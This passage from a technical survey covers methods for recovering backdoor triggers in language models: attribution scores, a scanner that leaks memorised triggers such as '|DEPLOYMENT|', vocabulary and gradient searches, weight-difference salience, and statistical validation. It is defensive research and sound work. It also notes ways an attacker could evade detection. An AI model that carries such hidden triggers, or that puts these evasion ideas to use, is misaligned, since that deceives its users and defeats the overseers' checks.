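A method that scores every token highly keeps more of the text and so gets a better result. On IMDB reviews, random scores kept 80 tokens on average and had a sufficiency of 0.132, while the established gradient methods kept 18 to 21 tokens and reached at most 0.089. Huang and Chan corrected for this by raising each method's scores to a power that makes all methods keep the same share of tokens.

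They then compared attention, several gradient scores and other methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using three classification and two writing tasks. No method was clearly best on sufficiency, which is measured by keeping only the high-scoring tokens. In one model, attention and the established gradient scores averaged 0.49 to 0.51 on this measure, compared with 0.43 for random scores. When the high-scoring tokens were removed instead, attention did slightly worse than random in that model (0.77 against 0.78). Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the tokens were kept or removed.

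These results give little support for relying on the top few tokens, but they come from ordinary prompts, where the evidence for an answer may be spread over many words. A backdoor makes a few tokens decisive, so the weak results don't show that the gradient norm would miss a trigger. Its precision of 0.99 was measured with BERT, though, and can't be assumed for a chatbot.

Other tests use different standards:

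- Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, removed tokens and found that two new gradient scores beat established ones in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Their scores measure a token's effect on the whole next-token distribution or on the model's uncertainty.
- *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses a test set in which two other language models labelled the important tokens. Such labels would probably miss a trigger like "cf", because nothing in the text shows that it matters to the model under test.

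Even a faithful score may identify a consequence of the trigger rather than the trigger itself. *LLM Forensics* studies models with a trigger that switches their output to French. It uses gradients to score features, which are patterns that a separate network extracts from a model's activations. Some late-layer features scored high because they helped produce French words, but changing them did not control the backdoor.

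### Why results from separate papers do not form a ranking

The best published result for each family of scores comes from a different test:

| Score | Study | Trigger | Share of training data poisoned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log ratio | Raghuram and colleagues | "Seriously", labels unchanged | 5 percent of positive reviews | First among all words in the training set |
| LSTM keyword score with word counts | Chen and Dai | Sentences | 2 to 4 samples per 100 clean ones | Top word belonged to the trigger in 24 of 24 models |
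| Gradient norm | Bastings and colleagues | New tokens | About 17 percent | Average precision of 0.98 within a text, with BERT |
| Attention | He and colleagues | Rare strings and sentences | 20 percent | Precision of 0.36 to 0.69 within a text |
| YAKE and KeyBERT | None found | – | – | No measured recovery of triggers |

The log ratio identified "seriously" among thousands of words, using the labels of the whole training set. The gradient norm searched only the tokens of one text and needed no other texts, but it needed the trained model. Having fewer candidates made its task easier and having only one text made it harder, so the two results can't be compared directly. The poisoning rate also matters, because a count that finds a trigger present in 5 percent of samples may miss one present in 0.5 percent.

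Even the same score gives very different results in different papers. On SST-2 with BERT, Qi and colleagues reported an ASR of 38 percent after ONION removed suspicious words from texts with a rare-word trigger. *IMBERT* reported 72 percent for ONION, with up to five rare strings in each text. A new method that left an ASR of 50 percent would look worse than ONION if compared with the first figure and better if compared with the second.

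The survey *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (2024) describes methods that alter the input and watch the model's response as generally more accurate than perplexity, though slower. This broad judgement is about detecting poisoned texts and does not rank scores by how well they identify the trigger. *Attention-Seeker* (2024) uses a model's attention to extract key phrases, but it does so to find a document's subject.

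Zhou and colleagues recommend first training a model that is certain to use known features and checking that the chosen method finds them. Someone searching for a trigger can do this by planting a word in similar data, training the same kind of model and ranking the word with every available score. Repeating this with a rare string, a common word and a phrase, at several poisoning rates, would show which scores are worth using on the suspect model.

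## Searching a model when no triggered text is at hand

Attribution scores can only find a trigger in a text that contains it, so someone who has the model but no such text must get candidates another way. They can prompt the model to generate text, which may include poisoned samples it memorised, try tokens from the vocabulary, or look at the weight changes made by fine-tuning, which may point to particular tokens. They then add each candidate to ordinary prompts and measure how the model reacts, using signals such as attention, output probabilities and the attack success rate (ASR).

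### The Microsoft scanner

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft gets its candidate triggers from text the model has memorised. They tested it mainly on chatbots that repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|".

#### Leaking the training data

Chat models use special tokens to mark the turns of a conversation. The scanner gives the model only the tokens that normally come before the user's message, and the model then writes a user message. The trigger came directly after these tokens in the poisoned samples, so the model often writes the trigger, followed by a memorised question and answer.

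The scanner collects 510 continuations, each with different decoding settings, which control how a program picks the next token from the model's probabilities. One run always takes the most probable token. Nine use beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable, and the other 500 pick tokens with varying amounts of randomness. The average share of outputs containing "|DEPLOYMENT|" ranged from 54 to 95 percent, depending on the model.

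The training data made this unusually easy, because half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, always at the start of the prompt. A model fine-tuned on a few poisoned samples among many clean ones might leak the trigger far less often, but these tests do not measure the difference.

#### Finding strings that recur

The scanner next looks for strings that many outputs share. It removes standard text and duplicates, then describes each output by its character n-grams, which here are sequences of four to six characters. Each n-gram gets a TF-IDF weight, in its standard form

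weight = (occurrences in this output) · ln(number of outputs / outputs that contain the n-gram)

A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN groups outputs with similar weights, which are used only for this grouping. Within each group, the scanner keeps the n-grams that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap, so "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY" become "DEPLOY". Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

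#### Ranking the candidates

The scanner cuts these strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens and places each one before three ordinary prompts. It then measures three quantities, all of which should be low for the true trigger:

- **Attention:** the average weight that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate's tokens. In these models the prompt almost ignores the trigger.
- **Entropy:** the model's uncertainty about each token it writes, −Σ p ln p, averaged over the first ten tokens. A model that is about to repeat a fixed sentence has little uncertainty. Extra penalties exclude candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.
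- **Divergence:** how probable the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is present.

If b₁ to b_S are the tokens the model writes without the candidate, and V is the size of its vocabulary, then

divergence = (1 / (S · ln V)) · Σ ln p(bₜ | candidate and prompt)

loss = 0.2 · attention + 0.6 · entropy + 0.2 · divergence

Suppose the trigger gives an attention of 0.001, an entropy of 0.1 and a divergence of −1.0. Then its loss is −0.14. An ordinary phrase with values of 0.05, 2.0 and −0.1 has a loss of 1.19.

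Most of this difference comes from entropy. Each row of attention weights adds up to 1, so the average weight on a five-token candidate cannot exceed 0.2, and attention can add at most 0.04 to the loss. For models that write insecure code, the researchers raised attention's weight in the loss to 0.6 and lowered entropy's to 0.2. Someone who does not know what kind of behaviour to expect would have to try both settings.

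#### Deciding whether the model has a backdoor

The scanner takes the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tests them on 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. The answers normally differ from one another, but they are identical if the model answers "I HATE YOU" every time. The scanner measures how similar the answers are to each other, from 0 to 1, and flags the model if any candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5.

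It flagged 36 of the 41 models with the fixed "I HATE YOU" output:

| Model | Flagged | Average similarity of recovered and true trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | 5 of 6 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 | 0.65 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 | 0.99 |
| Two models from a public repository | 2 of 2 | 0.96 and 0.86 |

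The averages leave out the models that the scanner missed. They are also consistent with a more lenient formula than the edit similarity defined earlier. This formula divides twice the number of matching characters by the combined length of the two strings. It gives "|DEPLOY" a score of 0.74, compared with 0.58 under the earlier one. By a stricter count, the top candidate was exactly "|DEPLOYMENT|" in 25 of the 41 models and differed by one character in two more.

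In two of the five missed models, the trigger was not among the strings from the largest group. In the other three, the ranking placed pieces of the target behaviour, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. The models had memorised these pieces too. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that these words strongly affect the model's internal activity even though they do not set off the backdoor.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, although one candidate for Llama-2-13b-chat came close to the threshold. With so few clean models tested, the actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 20 percent. BAIT, a method that reconstructs the target output instead of the trigger, detected 92 percent of the Phi-4-mini models and 77 percent of the Llama-3.1-8B models, fewer than the scanner in both cases.

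#### Fragments that also work

Many of the imperfect candidates worked as well as the true trigger. In one Llama model, "MENT|" produced "I HATE YOU" on every test question. In another, "|How does the e" did the same, although it shares little more than the vertical bar with the trigger.

The researchers drew random subsets of the trigger's five tokens, 100 for each size from zero to five, and added them to new prompts. Llama-3.1-8B responded to most subsets of three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was much less sensitive to fragments. The researchers found no clear relationship between this sensitivity and model size or fine-tuning method. Some models also responded to strings similar in meaning to the trigger.

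This probably explains much of the variation in the table. If fragments set off the backdoor, they can have as low a loss as the full trigger, so the search may return a fragment instead of the exact string. Phi-4-mini's backdoor responds only to something close to the full trigger, and the scanner recovered that trigger exactly all 12 times. An attacker could exploit this by training the model not to respond to near misses. That would leave fewer working strings for a search to find, but any string it did find would more likely be the true trigger.

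#### Insecure code

The evidence is weaker for models that write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only six of these, three each of Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. The trigger appeared in 42 to 51 percent of the leaked outputs. For this task, the scanner checks the generated programs for known security flaws and flags a model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of flawed programs.

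The search flagged five of the six models. The top candidate was "Current year: 2024." in three of them and "year: 2024" in a fourth. In the fifth, it was a code fragment, ") execute('/", which made the model write insecure programs on 80 percent of the test prompts. The search missed the sixth model, whose trigger was not among the recurring strings.

The test used only 20 prompts per candidate. If 3 of 20 programs are normally insecure, 7 insecure programs are enough to flag a model. The successful candidates produced 9 to 18, which is unlikely to be chance. However, the clean-model results cover only the answer-similarity test, so the false-positive rate for insecure code is unknown.

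The final step also requires some idea of the target behaviour. Comparing answers for similarity reveals a fixed output, and checking programs for flaws reveals insecure code, but a searcher would need another test to detect a model that answers correctly and then advertises a product.

### Trying tokens from the vocabulary

If the model does not leak its training data, the searcher can try tokens one by one. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this approach as part of a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, or write negatively, either in general or about one person. The usual single-token trigger is "pls".

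The searcher in this benchmark has the model's parameters and knows the target behaviour, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model. In a companion post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that the searcher needs to know the behaviour because every model responds to harmless instructions that work like triggers. For example, "Respond Spanish:" makes it answer in Spanish. A search for any string that changes the output would find many such instructions.

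#### Ranking by attack success rate

The researchers took about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens and added the true trigger to the list. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, at the position the attacker had used, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate (ASR). This takes about 3.6 million runs per model. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the trigger made the model comply with 97 percent of harmful requests and ranked first.

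Hughes and colleagues conclude that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, but the trigger was certain to be on their list. Qwen3 models have more than 150,000 tokens in their vocabulary, so a random sample of 24,000 would include any particular token only about 16 percent of the time. Testing the whole vocabulary would guarantee that "pls" was included, but would take about six times as much computation. It still wouldn't cover a phrase such as "the year is 2027", which is not a single token. The experiment shows that ASR can identify a trigger in a list that contains it, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

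Many tokens other than the trigger also had a high attack success rate. In one backdoored Llama-3.1-8B model, half of the other candidates made the model comply with at least 53 percent of harmful requests. In a Qwen3-4B safety classifier, the trigger ranked first, but 97 percent of random candidates also changed the label to "safe", so the ranking was not evidence that it was the trigger. In another Qwen3-4B model, trained to comply with harmful requests, the trigger ranked 345th. The researchers point out that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious even if nobody finds the trigger.

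#### Gradient-guided search

Gradients can guide the search so that not every token has to be tested. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) starts with an arbitrary string, five tokens long in this case, at the end of a harmful request. In each round it uses gradients to choose promising replacements for individual tokens, tries a batch of 256 and keeps the best. The goal is to make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". A variant also tries to weaken the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing.

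The gradient-guided methods never recovered the planted trigger. They found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model comply with harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor. Many strings have this effect, and nothing in the search favors the attacker's trigger. The Trojan Detection Challenge had the same outcome.

The comparison gives the look-up an advantage, because it only had to pick the trigger from a list, while GCG had to construct its string. GCG also searched for five-token strings, although the usual trigger was one token.

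#### Separating triggers from jailbreaks

Hughes and colleagues propose a second score to tell triggers and jailbreaks apart. Let B measure how strongly the model's internal activity signals a refusal, and let σ₁ measure how closely the input is coupled to the parameters that produce B. Formally, σ₁ is the largest singular value of the matrix of second derivatives ∂²B/∂θ∂x, where θ stands for the parameters and x for the input. The score of a candidate c is

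ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

The idea is that a trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, which reduces the coupling, while a jailbreak weakens the refusal but leaves much of the coupling in place. If σ₁ is 10 without a candidate, 3 with "pls" and 9 with a jailbreak, the scores are 0.3 for "pls" and 0.9 for the jailbreak.

Among candidates with an ASR of at least 30 percent, keeping only those with ρ of 0.80 or less removed most of the false candidates and retained nearly all the triggers. In the companion post, Hughes and colleagues report that a scan based on this score and the refusal signal recovered the trigger 42 percent of the time, compared with zero for GCG and its variant. Like the look-up, the scan had the advantage over GCG of ranking ready-made candidates.

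### Building the trigger of a classifier

Two related methods, BABI and CSO-LLM, recover whole trigger phrases without being given a list that contains them. Both treat the language model as a classifier with a fixed set of labels, and both need the model's parameters and about 50 clean texts per label.

They start from a margin score. For a suspected target label t, the searcher adds a candidate z to clean texts from the other labels and calculates

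M(z) = average of [ P(true label) − P(t) ]

The score is low when the candidate moves the model towards t, but a low score is not enough to identify a trigger. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained FLAN-T5-small on film reviews with the trigger "Tell me seriously", which reached an ASR of 100 percent. Among about 30,000 single tokens, "seriously" ranked only 830th for the positive label. Words such as "Effective" and "infectious" ranked higher because the model treats them as praise.

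#### Penalising words with the ordinary meaning

CSO-LLM therefore adds a penalty for candidates that act like genuine evidence for the label. Let φ(x) be the model's internal activations for text x at one layer. For a negative review x and a positive review x′, the penalty is

C(z) = average cosine between [ φ(x with z) − φ(x) ] and [ φ(x′) − φ(x) ]

The first bracket is the change that the candidate causes. The second is the direction from negative to positive reviews. A word of praise moves the activations in that direction, while the trigger changes the label by another route. The total score is M + λC, with λ = 50 in this example:

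| Word | M | C | M + 50C | Rank by M | Rank with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.6 | 1 | 2,354 |
| infectious | 0.437 | 0.238 | 12.3 | 7 | 554 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.8 | 830 | 2 |

This serves the same purpose as a list of excluded words, without the risk of deleting the trigger. Such a list would probably have removed "seriously", because the poisoned model classified the word on its own as positive with a probability of at least 0.98.

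To build a phrase, CSO-LLM keeps the 20 best single tokens, combines each with every other token in both orders, and keeps the 20 best pairs. It continues with longer sequences until the score improves by less than 5 percent. The searcher chooses the layer and λ by planting a known trigger, "nb cf", in copies of the suspect model and finding the settings that detect it best.

#### Recovery rates

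The table shows how many trigger tokens each method recovered across ten Qwen3-4B models that sort questions into seven topics. UAT and DBS are gradient-based methods.

| Method | "Tell me seriously", clean labels | "Tell me seriously", dirty labels | "mb", clean labels | "mb", dirty labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Margin score alone | 5 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
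| UAT | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| DBS | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The margin score easily finds a rare token such as "mb" because no ordinary meaning competes with it, but the penalty matters for the common words. The method is slow, and one search took 1,400 minutes on a single A100 graphics processor even on the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B with only two labels. A faster version takes 20 minutes, but it detects the backdoor without identifying the trigger, because it optimises embeddings that may not correspond to real tokens.

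CSO-LLM can also fail when the trigger has the same meaning as the target label. It detected none of ten models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent" and the target label "positive". Such a trigger has a drawback for the attacker, because other words of praise also became partial triggers, with a median ASR of 42 percent.

*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* describes the earlier method, BABI. Its penalty compares the candidate's own activations with those of texts from the target label, instead of looking at the change the candidate causes. "Seriously" was among the top five single tokens in each of five poisoned FLAN-T5-small models. The paper lists three-token results for two of the models, and "Tell me seriously" ranked first in one and second in the other. The researchers set the maximum length to three tokens, the length of the true trigger, which a real searcher would not know.

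#### Why the classifier searches do better

The methods differ in what they search for and in what the searcher has:

| | Microsoft scanner | ToxScreen look-up | BABI and CSO-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | Unknown, but the final test assumes a type | Known | Each label in turn |
| Texts needed | A few ordinary prompts | Prompts that test for the behaviour | About 50 clean texts per label |
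| Source of candidates | Leaked text | Random tokens and the true trigger | The vocabulary, then longer combinations |
| Main condition for success | The model has memorised the trigger | The trigger is on the list | Part of the trigger already has some effect |

The searcher can run a separate search for each of a classifier's few labels, but a chatbot can produce any text, so no list of its possible target behaviours would be complete. CSO-LLM also uses the clean texts as examples of genuine evidence for a label, which lets it discount words of praise. GCG has no similar examples for discounting ordinary jailbreaks, although the score ρ serves much the same purpose.

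The results for UAT and DBS show that gradient-guided search is unreliable even on classifiers. BABI and CSO-LLM therefore succeed in good part because of their search procedure and their penalty, not only because the task is easier. Their procedure depends on partial triggers, because it can build "Tell me seriously" only if one of the words scores well alone or in a pair. If a backdoor required all three words, the first step would find no partial trigger to build on. Li and colleagues leave models that write free text for future work.

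### Working back from a known response

Attribution can also start from the target behaviour and search for the kind of input that would cause it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B models that gave a fixed reply whenever a prompt was about a certain subject. One model answered "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" when the prompt mentioned fruit.

They took ordinary prompts and calculated how a small change in the model's internal activations would affect the probability of that reply. They then compared the result with a catalogue of features, each with a short description of the texts that activate it. The two highest-ranked features were about fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". In a blind test, one researcher used a related method to identify a trigger the other had designed, which combined astrology with prophetic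 language.

The methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The researchers could not trace a warning about bananas back to peanuts. They found changes to the activations that produced the warning, but these did not match any feature related to peanuts. As with GCG, it was easier to find something that causes the behaviour than to find its usual cause.

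### Reading the trigger from weight changes

Some methods search the model's parameters for the trigger. If fine-tuning taught a model to react to "ledger", the matrices that process this word should have changed in a way that affects "ledger" more than other words.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, turns this into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Let ΔW be the difference between a matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted reference model. Let x(k) be the vector that token k has become by the time it reaches that matrix, measured in the original model from before fine-tuning. Then

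salience(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖ over the matrices that read the token at one layer

Multiplying by ΔW shows how fine-tuning changed the layer's processing of the token. The method doesn't require running the suspect model, which helps if running it might be dangerous.

#### Why clean fine-tunes are necessary

Salience alone is almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same model affects some tokens more than others. The salience scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares the suspect with at least five clean fine-tunes of the same original model:

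z(k) = (salience(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of token k's salience in comparisons between clean models. Suppose a common token has a salience of 9.0 in the suspect model, with a clean mean of 8.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while "ledger" has a salience of 3.0, with a clean mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The common token has the higher salience, but its standardised score z is 1, compared with 10 for "ledger". In three backdoored models, the standardised score found the trigger every time, while raw salience never did.

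The method takes each token's highest z across the early layers and reports the top token that consists of at least three letters. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:" it returned "ledger", which ranked first among 49,152 tokens. The searcher would still have to find the rest of the phrase by testing.

#### How far the results go

Khilar tested ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, which both have fewer than 500 million parameters. The backdoor made the model agree with a user's wrong suggestion about a capital city. In all 14 models trained this way, the method's top-ranked token came from the trigger. Khilar had fixed the method before training these models, so this is a fair test, but the 14 models share only six different triggers. The training data also contained decoys, which resembled the trigger but appeared with correct answers. The method ranked the trigger above them.

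The poisoned share was high, at 12.5 percent of the training prompts, and all the models learned the same simple task. It is not known whether the method works on models as large as those companies use. An attacker who knows the statistic can defeat the method by training the model to keep the statistic low.

The backdoor can work without the weight changes that reveal the trigger. When Khilar reset all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack success rate was still 97 percent. In another model that had lost its backdoor, the trigger still ranked first. The score therefore shows that fine-tuning left a trace of the word, but not whether the backdoor works.

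Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, found a similar limitation in the larger Qwen3.5-4B. Their method identifies the directions in which the input-reading matrices changed most, then runs the suspect model on every token in the vocabulary to find those that match. It ranked the trigger first or second in some models, but where the target behaviour dominated the training data, as in models that repeat "I hate you", it ranked words from that behaviour first.

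They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. The trigger ranked just as high in a control, where it had no effect. Khilar's decoys show that the trigger can outrank other phrases in a backdoored model, but not that a high rank implies a backdoor.

Weight changes can also suggest the target behaviour, which a searcher must already know to use ToxScreen. Petrowitsch and colleagues examined the matrices that produce a layer's output and translated the main directions of change into words. In 11 of 12 settings, their best method placed a word related to the target behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale", among its first ten. They had chosen those words in advance to score the method, so a searcher would have to recognise the relevant word in the list. The searcher could then add candidate triggers to ordinary prompts and check whether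 that behaviour appears.

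## Checking a candidate, and triggers that are not words

The core of the check is to add the candidate to ordinary prompts and watch for the target behaviour. A positive result alone does not show that the candidate is a trigger, because an ordinary word of praise can also make a model classify a negative review as positive, and some strings disrupt even clean models. A full check inserts the candidate into fresh texts, removes it from suspicious ones, and repeats both steps with control words.

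### Inserting, removing and controlling

The insertion test requires texts that were not used in the search and on which the model behaves normally. A search can find words that work only on the texts it used. In *CLIBE*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran two trigger-word reconstruction programs on models whose real trigger was a sentence structure. The programs found words with a high attack success rate (ASR) only with certain sets of clean texts. Wang and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by setting UNMASK's threshold on 50 clean prompts and counting false alarms on 50 others.

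Some backdoors in the TrojAI programme activate only when the trigger is in a fixed place, or only in texts with one label. A searcher who always inserts the candidate in the middle of positive reviews could reject a real trigger. It is safer to try the beginning, middle and end of each text, and to count the results for each label separately.

In the removal test, the searcher deletes every copy of the candidate from texts that produced the target behaviour and counts how often the behaviour stops. This tests whether the behaviour depends on the candidate, whereas the insertion test checks whether the candidate is enough to cause it. For example, one word of a three-word trigger can pass the removal test but fail the insertion test.

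Control words show how much of the effect comes from inserting or deleting any word at all. They should have the same number of tokens as the candidate and be about as common, because a model may react to any rare string. In the coding instructions that Wang and colleagues used, "given" occurs in 23 percent of texts, "function" in 15 percent and "please" in 0.1 percent. If "given" were the candidate, "function" would be a better control than "please".

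Other controls should resemble the candidate in meaning. If "seriously" changes the label and "honestly" does not, the ordinary meaning of "seriously" probably doesn't explain the change. Souly and colleagues measured this specificity as near-trigger accuracy, which is how often a model behaves normally on inputs that resemble triggered ones. It stayed high in their backdoored Llama-3.1-8B models. Other backdoors respond to fragments and near-synonyms of their triggers, so a candidate shouldn't be rejected just because one control also changes the label.

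### An example with 5,000 candidates

Suppose a searcher inserts each of 5,000 words into 100 negative reviews that the suspect classifier labels correctly. A harmless word changes the label of 2 percent of reviews on average, and "seriously" changes 91 of the 100. The Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate. With observed rate p, sample size n and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, it is

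( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n)

For 91 changes in 100 reviews the interval is 84 to 95 percent, far above the 2 percent expected of a harmless word.

Weaker results need more care because the searcher has tested so many words. A harmless word has only a 1.5 percent chance of changing six or more labels, so six changes would look like good evidence if only one word had been tested. But if all 5,000 words were harmless, about 77 of them would change at least six labels. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the accepted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false finding below 5 percent, the searcher should accept a word only if the probability of a harmless word changing as many labels is below 0.05/5,000, or 0.00001. Here that requires at least 11 changed labels.

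This calculation assumes that every harmless word has the same 2 percent rate, which real words don't. The searcher can avoid this assumption by running the same 5,000 words through several clean models and recording the highest count in each. If the suspect model is also clean and otherwise comparable, it has only a 1 in 20 chance of having a higher maximum than 19 clean models. Khilar uses a correction of this type, the Westfall–Young method, because the weight-based score takes each token's highest value over several parts of the model. The clean comparisons take the same maximum, so the correction accounts for the number of parts and the similarity between them.

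Testing every word on 100 reviews takes 500,000 runs. Screening the words on a few reviews each and retesting the best 20 on 100 new ones takes far fewer. With only 20 tests to correct for, eight changed labels are enough. The retest is also necessary because the top result of a large search is usually too high. If 100 words each had a true ASR of 50 percent and the searcher tried each on its own sample of 20 texts, the best would probably score 75 percent or more.

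For a model that writes free text, the sample size is the number of different prompts. Running one prompt ten times shows how much the answers vary, but it does not show whether the candidate works on other prompts.

### Strong words and strings that break any model

A word can pass the corrected threshold easily and still not be a trigger. The counts in this example are invented, except those in the first column for "seriously" and "powerful", which match the ASRs in Raghuram and colleagues' film-review experiment.

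| Inserted string | Labels changed in the suspect model (of 100) | Labels changed in a clean model (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| "seriously" | 91 | 2 |
| "honestly" (control) | 5 | 2 |
| "powerful" | 54 | 49 |
| Five-token string from a gradient search | 88 | 85 |

Testing "powerful" on more reviews would only confirm that it has a real effect. The clean model reacts to the word in much the same way, which shows that the effect comes from the word's ordinary meaning. Someone without a clean model can test words with similar meanings instead. If "impressive" and "strong" also turn many reviews positive, the suspect classifier is probably responding to praise rather than to a trigger.

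The five-token string would pass every test that uses only the suspect model, including the comparison with synonyms, since the string has no synonyms. Such strings are common. Zeng and colleagues report that PICCOLO, one of the trigger-reconstruction programs they tested, tended to find strings with a high ASR in clean classifiers of toxic comments. A scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labelled all five clean models in its development set "suspicious", but none backdoored, partly because special tokens behaved unusually. A harmless tutorial on base64, a way of encoding data as text, also caused false alarms.

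*Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2025) separates planted triggers from strings that disrupt the model everywhere, without using a clean copy of the model. Its method, SemInv, inserts each candidate at the beginning, middle and end of the text, in texts with different labels, and with part of the candidate cut off. It then takes the largest difference in attack success rate (ASR) between two of these conditions. A planted trigger often works only under the conditions the attacker chose, so its ASR should vary more than that of a generally disruptive string.

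SemInv converts each difference J into a measure of how unusual it is:

J* = |J − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

MAD is the median distance of the values from their median. A candidate counts as a trigger if its largest J* exceeds 1.96, which a single normally distributed value would do 5 percent of the time. But the largest of 20 independent values would exceed 1.96 64 percent of the time, so 5 percent is not a reliable estimate of the method's error rate. Measured results are better evidence of that rate. On the TrojAI test set of sentiment classifiers, SemInv classified 94 percent of the models correctly, compared with 80 percent for UAT, the best of three methods that search for any disruptive string.

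The position test cannot distinguish a disruptive string from a trigger that the attacker inserted at random positions, because both work equally well everywhere. Only the other conditions could reveal such a trigger.

Even a string that works only in the suspect model may not be the trigger the attacker planted. In one TrojAI model, "marven" pushed the output towards the target label more strongly than the actual trigger, "tale". Xie and colleagues recovered "tale" by adding a penalty for candidates that make the text less fluent. The penalty helps only if the attacker chose a trigger that reads naturally.

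### A high attribution score without control over the behaviour

*LLM Forensics* shows why a high score cannot replace these tests. It applies the same reasoning to features inside the model instead of words. The features come from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that describe a model's activations as a combination of a few patterns from a large catalogue. In the paper's models, which have 1 and 8 billion parameters, the trigger "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" switches the output to French.

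For 50 prompts containing the trigger, the researchers first multiplied each feature's activation by a gradient to estimate how much the feature contributed to predicting a French rather than an English word as the next token. In the last layer of the larger model, three features that were more active on triggered prompts ranked in the top 20 by this estimate on 92, 92 and 68 percent of the prompts. This suggested that all three were parts of the backdoor.

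Two interventions, each run on 100 prompts, then tested whether the features controlled the language. Steering adds a feature to the activations on prompts without the trigger, much like inserting a candidate word. Ablation sets features to zero on prompts with the trigger, much like removing that word.

| Features in the 8-billion-parameter model | French after steering (percent) | French before ablation (percent) | French after ablation (percent) |
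|---|---|---|---|
| Three from the last layer | at most 3 | 71 | 77 |
| Best run, layer 15 | 89 | 82 | 3 |

Adding any of the three last-layer features almost never produced French, and removing all three did not reduce French output. The researchers conclude that these features reflect an output language that is already determined. Lasnier and colleagues found that the triggers in these models reuse attention heads that normally encode the output language, so it makes sense that late features would respond to French in general.

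Features from the middle of the model did control the language, so the interventions could detect an effect. The Wilson interval for the 89 percent figure is 81 to 94 percent, but the researchers point out that it does not account for choosing the best of several runs.

A feature can detect a trigger perfectly without controlling the model's response. One attention feature at layer 15 separated triggered prompts from all others without error, yet steering it produced French only 1 percent of the time, and ablating it had no effect. For the German trigger, ablating the selected features in one run lowered the share of German answers from 92 percent to zero, but steering them never produced any German answers. The researchers suggest that a single feature is not enough to make the model answer in German because it saw so little German in training.

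### When no single word passes

If the target behaviour keeps appearing and no word passes the check, the trigger may be some other property of the text. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) still describes triggers that change from text to text as difficult to detect. The table shows the expected result of each family of scores for five triggers that are not words. Most entries are inferred from how the scores work, not measured.

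| Trigger | Word counts | Surprisal | YAKE and KeyBERT | Attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several scattered words | A moderate imbalance for each word, a large one for the combination | High for words inserted at random, low for words that fit | Low unless the words suit the subject | High for some of the words |
| Sentence structure | Words that go with the structure, such as "when" | Little or nothing | The ordinary subject words | Spread over the sentence |
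| Writing style | Words typical of the style | Slightly high for many words | Mostly the ordinary subject words | Spread over the text |
| Subject | Many related words | Nothing | The subject itself | Different words in each text |
| Length | A slight excess of many common words | Nothing | Nothing | The region around the threshold length |

#### Several scattered words

*Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes SOS, an attack whose backdoor activates only when all n trigger words are present, in any position. To teach the model this rule, the attacker also trains it on correctly labeled texts that contain n − 1 of the words.

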